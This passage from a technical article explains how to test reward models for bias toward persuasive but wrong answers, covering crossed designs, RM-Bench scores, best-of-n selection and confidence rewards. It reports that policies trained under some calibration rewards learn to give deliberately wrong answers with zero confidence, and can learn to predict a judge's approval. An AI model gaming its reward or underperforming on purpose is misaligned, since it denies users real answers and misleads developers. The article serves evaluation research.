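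Two groups then judge the answers separately. Fact-checkers see only a bare list of each answer's claims, so that good prose can't influence them. People who don't know the truth read the full answers and rate how convincing they are. The researchers can find these raters by asking the question first and excluding anyone who already knows the answer. They should ask the raters how likely each answer is to be true, not how good it is, since many students enjoyed Dr. Fox without thinking they had learned anything.

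These ratings show whether the rewriting worked. If the persuasive versions don't convince more people than the plain ones, the test isn't measuring persuasion. The correct and wrong persuasive versions should also be about equally convincing. Otherwise, a scorer may rate the wrong one higher because it is better written.

### A scorer with 75% accuracy

Suppose a reward model gives these mean rewards:

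| | Plain | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Wrong | 1.0 | 3.8 |

Each answer can be plain or persuasive, so there are four ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. If every question followed these mean scores, the correct answer would win three of the four pairings, for an average accuracy of 75%. But it would lose the pairing that matters most here, because the plain correct answer scores 3.5 and the persuasive wrong one scores 3.8.

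The effect of correctness is its average benefit across the two styles, and the effect of persuasion is its average benefit across correct and wrong answers:

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{(5.0-3.8)+(3.5-1.0)}{2} = 1.85$$

$$\text{persuasion} = \frac{(5.0-3.5)+(3.8-1.0)}{2} = 2.15$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.3, which equals the plain correct answer's mean score minus the persuasive wrong answer's. The two differences are equal for any four means.

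Persuasion adds 2.8 points to a wrong answer's score but only 1.5 to a correct one's, so the correct answer's lead shrinks from 2.5 points when both answers are plain to 1.2 when both are persuasive.

A smaller test might leave out persuasive wrong answers and measure only the effect of correctness on plain answers (2.5 points) and the effect of persuasion on correct ones (1.5 points). Those results would predict that the plain correct answer beats the persuasive wrong one by 1 point, but it actually loses by 0.3.

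If the gap in the decisive pairing has a standard deviation of 2 points across questions, researchers need about 350 questions for an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 0.3 points. They would have to write and fact-check 1,400 answers, four per question, and collect 7,000 ratings if five people judge each answer. This design is the most expensive, but it measures the gap in that pairing directly.

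### Adding the role instruction

The researchers then score the same answers under a prompt that begins "You are an experienced GP". They also need a control prompt with a neutral extra sentence, because, as Fein and colleagues' tests suggested, any addition can disturb a ranking. The results might look like this:

| Prompt | Correct, plain | Wrong, persuasive | Lead of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
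| Question only | 3.5 | 3.8 | −0.3 |
| Neutral extra sentence | 3.7 | 4.0 | −0.3 |
| GP role | 4.1 | 5.2 | −1.1 |

Only the leads are comparable across prompts. Here the role instruction moves the scorer 0.8 points further toward the persuasive wrong answer.

The answers have to make sense under every prompt, so they can't include phrases such as "In my practice". This part of the test therefore measures how the instruction affects the scorer, but not how a full performance of the role does. To measure that, the researchers need a second set of persuasive answers written in the GP's voice. Even then, the test can't show what a policy would learn to write during training, because the answers are fixed.

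### Matching length and content

Persuasive answers are often longer, and many reward models favor length. Researchers can match word counts, but padding a plain answer makes it worse in a new way. A better method is to write each version at two lengths and report the results for each length separately, although this doubles the number of answers to write.

Rewriting can also change an answer's content. The persuasive correct reply about antibiotics mentions side effects, while the plain one doesn't, so a scorer could prefer the persuasive reply because it's more informative. Fact-checkers can compare the claims in each pair and reject pairs whose claims differ. When detail is itself the persuasive feature, researchers should add equal amounts of true detail to the correct answer and false detail to the wrong one.

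### The RM-Bench grid

RM-Bench, which Liu and colleagues released in 2024, is the best-known test that crosses correctness with presentation. For each of its 1,327 prompts, it has correct and wrong answers in three styles, which makes nine pairings:

| Style of the correct answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
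| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed, with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The correct answer has the richer style in the easy pairings, and the wrong answer has it in the hard ones. For factual chat, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert errors into its own answers, and people checked that the original was correct and the altered version wrong. For mathematics and code, they checked correctness with answer keys and automatic tests.

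Scores have risen a lot since then. The next table gives accuracy in percent for two models from the original paper and three newer ones. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reprints the newer scores from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), so those are the developers' own figures.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward–Llama, 8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
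| SOLAR, 10.7B (2024) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Skywork-V2–Qwen, 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-V2–Llama, 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-V2–Llama, 8B, trained on a larger set | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The V2 models learned from 26 million comparisons, which the developers selected using human checks and LLM judges guided by human preferences. The last model in the table used 40 million. Their scores support the view that better training pairs can largely remove a known bias. But many other reward models still do poorly. In *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), five reward models averaged only 52.5% on the hard pairings, with scores from 44.6% to 60.0%.

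RM-Bench varies only length and formatting, so a high score doesn't show that a model resists persuasion in general. Skywork-V2–Llama scored 86.5% on the hard pairings, but it also gave 2.52 extra points for invented details about events that never happened.

Hard accuracy alone can also mislead. In the original paper's list of the 20 best models, SOLAR had the highest hard accuracy. But it did worse on the easy pairings than on the hard ones, which suggests it favored plain answers. When styles matched, it was worse at detecting errors than the 2024 Skywork model.

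Wang, Donoway and Murfet deliberately produced a similar shift by changing how much each training pair counted and retraining a 9-billion-parameter reward model. Its accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on hard comparisons, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on easy ones and from 70.6% to 69.1% on normal ones. The retrained model relied less on style but was no better at finding errors. The researchers had also used RM-Bench to choose the weights, so it wasn't an independent test. On RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

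Length is a further problem, because concise chat answers average 40 tokens, while the detailed wrong ones average 406 without Markdown and 489 with it. A preference for an answer ten times as long may reflect its information as well as its style. Even when both chat answers are detailed, the wrong one is about 16% longer on average.

RM-Bench requires only 7,962 scores and no new human ratings, so it is a sensible first check for crude style bias, as long as the developer reports all three accuracies.

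### Giving the same advocate both sides

A scorer may prefer a wrong answer because a better writer produced it. An evaluation can separate the effect of writing skill from the effect of correctness by having two policies argue for opposite answers to a question and then swap sides.

Suppose policy A is more persuasive than policy B, and one defends the right answer while the other defends the wrong one. A scorer picks A's argument 80% of the time when A defends the right answer and 60% of the time when A defends the wrong one. Researchers who tested only the first case would report 80% accuracy. Averaged over both cases, the scorer's accuracy is (80 + 40)/2 = 60%, and it picks A 70% of the time.

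The Bradley–Terry formula puts the two influences on one scale. If $c$ is the advantage of being right and $a$ is A's advantage as a writer, then

$$c + a = \log\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.39, \qquad c - a = \log\frac{0.4}{0.6} = -0.41$$

which gives $c = 0.49$ and $a = 0.90$. A's skill counts almost twice as much as the truth.

A single model can also write both arguments, as GPT-4o did for Ghate and colleagues. Human checks found that 98.6% of the samples expressed the intended values and styles. Without an answer key, this design can show whether a scorer prefers a stance, but not how accurate the scorer is.

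This design needs an answer key and two arguments per question, but no ratings of persuasiveness, so it takes much less work than the full crossed test. It doesn't show which qualities made A more persuasive. It can also overstate the scorer's accuracy if policies write weak arguments for answers they would label wrong, as Khan and colleagues suspected of their debaters.

### Accuracy as the number of samples grows

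Pairwise tests can miss a rare, high-scoring kind of answer that best-of-$n$ selection would find. Researchers test for this by sampling many answers to each question, selecting the one the reward model scores highest among the first $n$, and checking whether it is correct.

Consider a policy that gives a plain correct answer 60% of the time, a plain wrong answer 35% of the time, and a persuasive wrong answer 5% of the time. With the mean rewards from the worked example, the reward model picks a persuasive wrong answer whenever there is one. Otherwise it picks a correct answer, unless every sample is a plain error. Its accuracy is

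$$0.95^n - 0.35^n$$

| Samples | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer is correct | 60% | 80% | 44% | 4% |

The same reward model ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one 87.5% of the time, so it would score well on an ordinary benchmark. A developer who tested only four samples would also be satisfied with it.

Liu, Miao and colleagues tested selection from fixed pools of 16, 64 and 256 answers. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the chosen answers for quality and needless length, so their results don't show whether accuracy rose or fell. *Skill-RM* (2026) also includes a fixed-pool test.

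Using a judge is especially risky here because selection favors unusual answers. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes an automatic story evaluator that agreed with people's votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but cautions that this doesn't show that it agrees with people about what a policy writes after optimization. Researchers should therefore grade the chosen answers with an answer key or new human fact-checks.

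With 500 questions and up to 64 samples per question, a policy writes 32,000 answers. Graders need to see only the chosen ones, at most 2,000 for four values of $n$. The test detects failures that a policy can already produce, but it can miss those that would become common only after reinforcement learning. It also doesn't identify which feature of an answer raised its score, so someone has to read the highest-scoring wrong answers.

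The researchers can repeat the test with a role prompt. They should compare each curve with its own starting point, because the role may make the policy less accurate before any selection.

### Scoring stated confidence

To test calibration, researchers can use the Brier score as a penalty. If an answer states confidence $c$, the penalty is $(1-c)^2$ when it is right and $c^2$ when it is wrong. Suppose a policy is right 60% of the time. The average penalties for claiming 90% and 60% confidence are

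$$0.6 \times 0.1^2 + 0.4 \times 0.9^2 = 0.33$$

$$0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$$

A policy that is right with probability $p$ and states confidence $c$ has an average penalty of $p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$. The second term is zero only when $c = p$, so stating confidence honestly gives the lowest penalty for any $p$.

Researchers can test whether a reward model favors calibrated confidence by collecting answers of which 60% are right, attaching the same confidence to all of them, and recording the average reward. They repeat this for each confidence level from 0% to 100%. If the average reward is highest at 60%, the reward model favors calibrated confidence for this group of answers. If it is highest at 100%, a policy trained against the reward model would be rewarded for overclaiming.

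This test takes little work when an answer key exists. When answers express confidence in words such as "probably", readers must also say what probability they think those words mean. The test doesn't measure how useful the answers are, and it doesn't count false supporting details when the final answer is right.

### Confidence rewards that pay for deliberate errors

The Brier rule can reward a policy for not trying when it is used as a training reward. A policy that answers "Unknown" with 0% confidence gets a penalty of zero, because the answer is certain to be wrong and the stated confidence reflects that. A policy that attempts an answer and accurately states a 60% chance of being right gets an average penalty of 0.24.

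Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed that small language models can learn to do this. They also studied rewards that add a point for a correct answer:

$$\text{right: } 1 - k(1-c)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } -k\,c^2$$

Here $k$ sets the weight on calibration. A policy that states its true chance of success, $p$, receives an average reward of $p - k\,p(1-p)$. With a 40% chance, that is 0.16 if $k = 1$ and −0.08 if $k = 2$. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence receives zero in both cases. It therefore gets more reward than a calibrated attempt when $k = 2$ and the chance of success is below 50%, but never when $k = 1$.

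Tan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on several question sets. The table below gives accuracy in percent. For the first set, they removed two source texts at random from each question, which made some questions much harder.

| Training reward | Sources removed, easy | Sources removed, medium | Sources removed, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
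| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 32.3 | 41.9 |
| Correctness and Brier, $k = 1$ | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 31.2 | 39.8 |
| Correctness and Brier, $k = 2$ | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| Brier only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With $k = 2$, the policy lost more than half its accuracy on the hard questions with missing sources and about a sixth on the easy ones. It gave up completely on DeepMath. Accuracy on BigMath's hard questions barely changed, even though the policy had answered only about a third of them correctly. A bad incentive evidently doesn't always produce the behavior it rewards, and Tan and colleagues don't establish when it does.

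*Beyond Binary Rewards* proposed the safe version, with $k = 1$. This version still depends on accurate grading. If a policy is right 60% of the time but a judge accepts 80% of its answers, the reward is highest when the policy claims 80% confidence, so the policy learns to predict the judge's approval. A developer should therefore track accuracy on an answer key during training, along with how often the policy declines to answer.

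### Measuring rhetoric and checking reasons

Evaluators can also count rhetorical features directly. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compares a text's rhetoric with the support it offers for its claims. Its examples include a hedged claim that some studies suggest sleep loss may impair one kind of memory, and an emphatic claim that, "without question", sleep loss impairs attention and destroys the brain's capacity to retain what it has learned.

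His main measure, form-meaning divergence, is meant to capture how far rhetorical devices per sentence exceed signs of grounding, such as words like "may" and phrases that point to evidence. A second measure compares genuine signs of uncertainty with performed hesitancy, which sounds careful without saying what is uncertain. A third measures how evenly a text uses different rhetorical devices.

Bakhshi applied the measures to 225 argumentative texts, split equally among human experts, other human writers and language models. The language models' texts had greater divergence than those of either human group and about twice as much performed hesitancy. However, the models had instructions to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty, while the human authors were writing for magazines and websites, so the instructions may explain part of the difference.

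A language model can do the counting, so these measures take little effort to apply. Researchers could use them to see what a persuasive rewrite changed or how a policy's prose changed during training. But the measures don't include a fact-check, so a reference to an invented study would presumably count as a sign of grounding.

Some reward models write out reasons before they choose an answer, and researchers can check those reasons as well, which can reveal problems that accuracy doesn't show. *RightDiff* (2026) measures "spurious correctness", a right verdict reached without the right evidence. Training one such model on verdicts alone raised its agreement with human choices slightly, from 74.5% to 75.1%. But the model identified only 54.1% of the annotators' main reasons, down from 68.3%, and spurious correctness rose from 10.8% to 22.5%.

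This check requires a set of reference reasons, and in this case a language model reconstructed them. A reward model's stated reasons may also not be what determined its verdict.

### When judges share the same errors

Developers often replace fact-checkers with a language model to save money. If that model misses 5% of plainly written wrong answers and 30% of persuasive ones, 30 of every 100 persuasive wrong answers enter the test labeled "correct". The test loses many of its hardest cases, and a reward model that prefers those answers is scored as correct.

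Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 30% of persuasive errors, a majority vote misses about 22% when their misses are independent, but 30% when they all miss the same errors.

In their automated search for biases, Wang and colleagues expected the choice of judge to matter little if the judge was capable enough. That is reasonable for triple spaces, which any capable judge can notice, but less so for a believable false quotation. Researchers can test the judge by planting known errors in plain and persuasive answers and measuring how often it misses them in each. People should then check a sample of the judge's other verdicts.

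### Scoring the role separately from the truth

For some role prompts, such as the stubborn grandmother, a convincing performance is the goal, so only the performance needs a score. For the student debater, one group of raters can judge how persuasive the speech is while fact-checkers look for invented evidence. The GP's answer needs scores for both performance and accuracy, but a high performance score shouldn't make up for a medical error.

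Adding a performance score to an accuracy score can let a wrong answer outscore a correct one. If performance earns up to 5 points and accuracy earns 3, a wrong answer with a perfect performance gets 5, while a correct answer with a performance score of 1 gets 4. Multiplying the performance score by 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one prevents this.

*RightDiff* provides some evidence for multiplying, though it comes from training reward models, not from role-play. The paper rewarded a model both for picking the right answer and for giving the right reasons. When the two rewards were added, the model could still earn credit for plausible reasons after a wrong verdict. Multiplying them raised its RM-Bench accuracy from 74.0% to 76.1% and cut spurious correctness from 10.2% to 5.1%.

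The same multiplication would give the grandmother zero, so annotators have to decide for each prompt which claims need to be true. This is easy for a GP or a character in a novel. It is harder for the museum curator, because the prompt calls for mystery and intrigue but also for artefacts that a museum could exhibit. Annotators should decide before they see any answers, because a persuasive answer may influence their decision.
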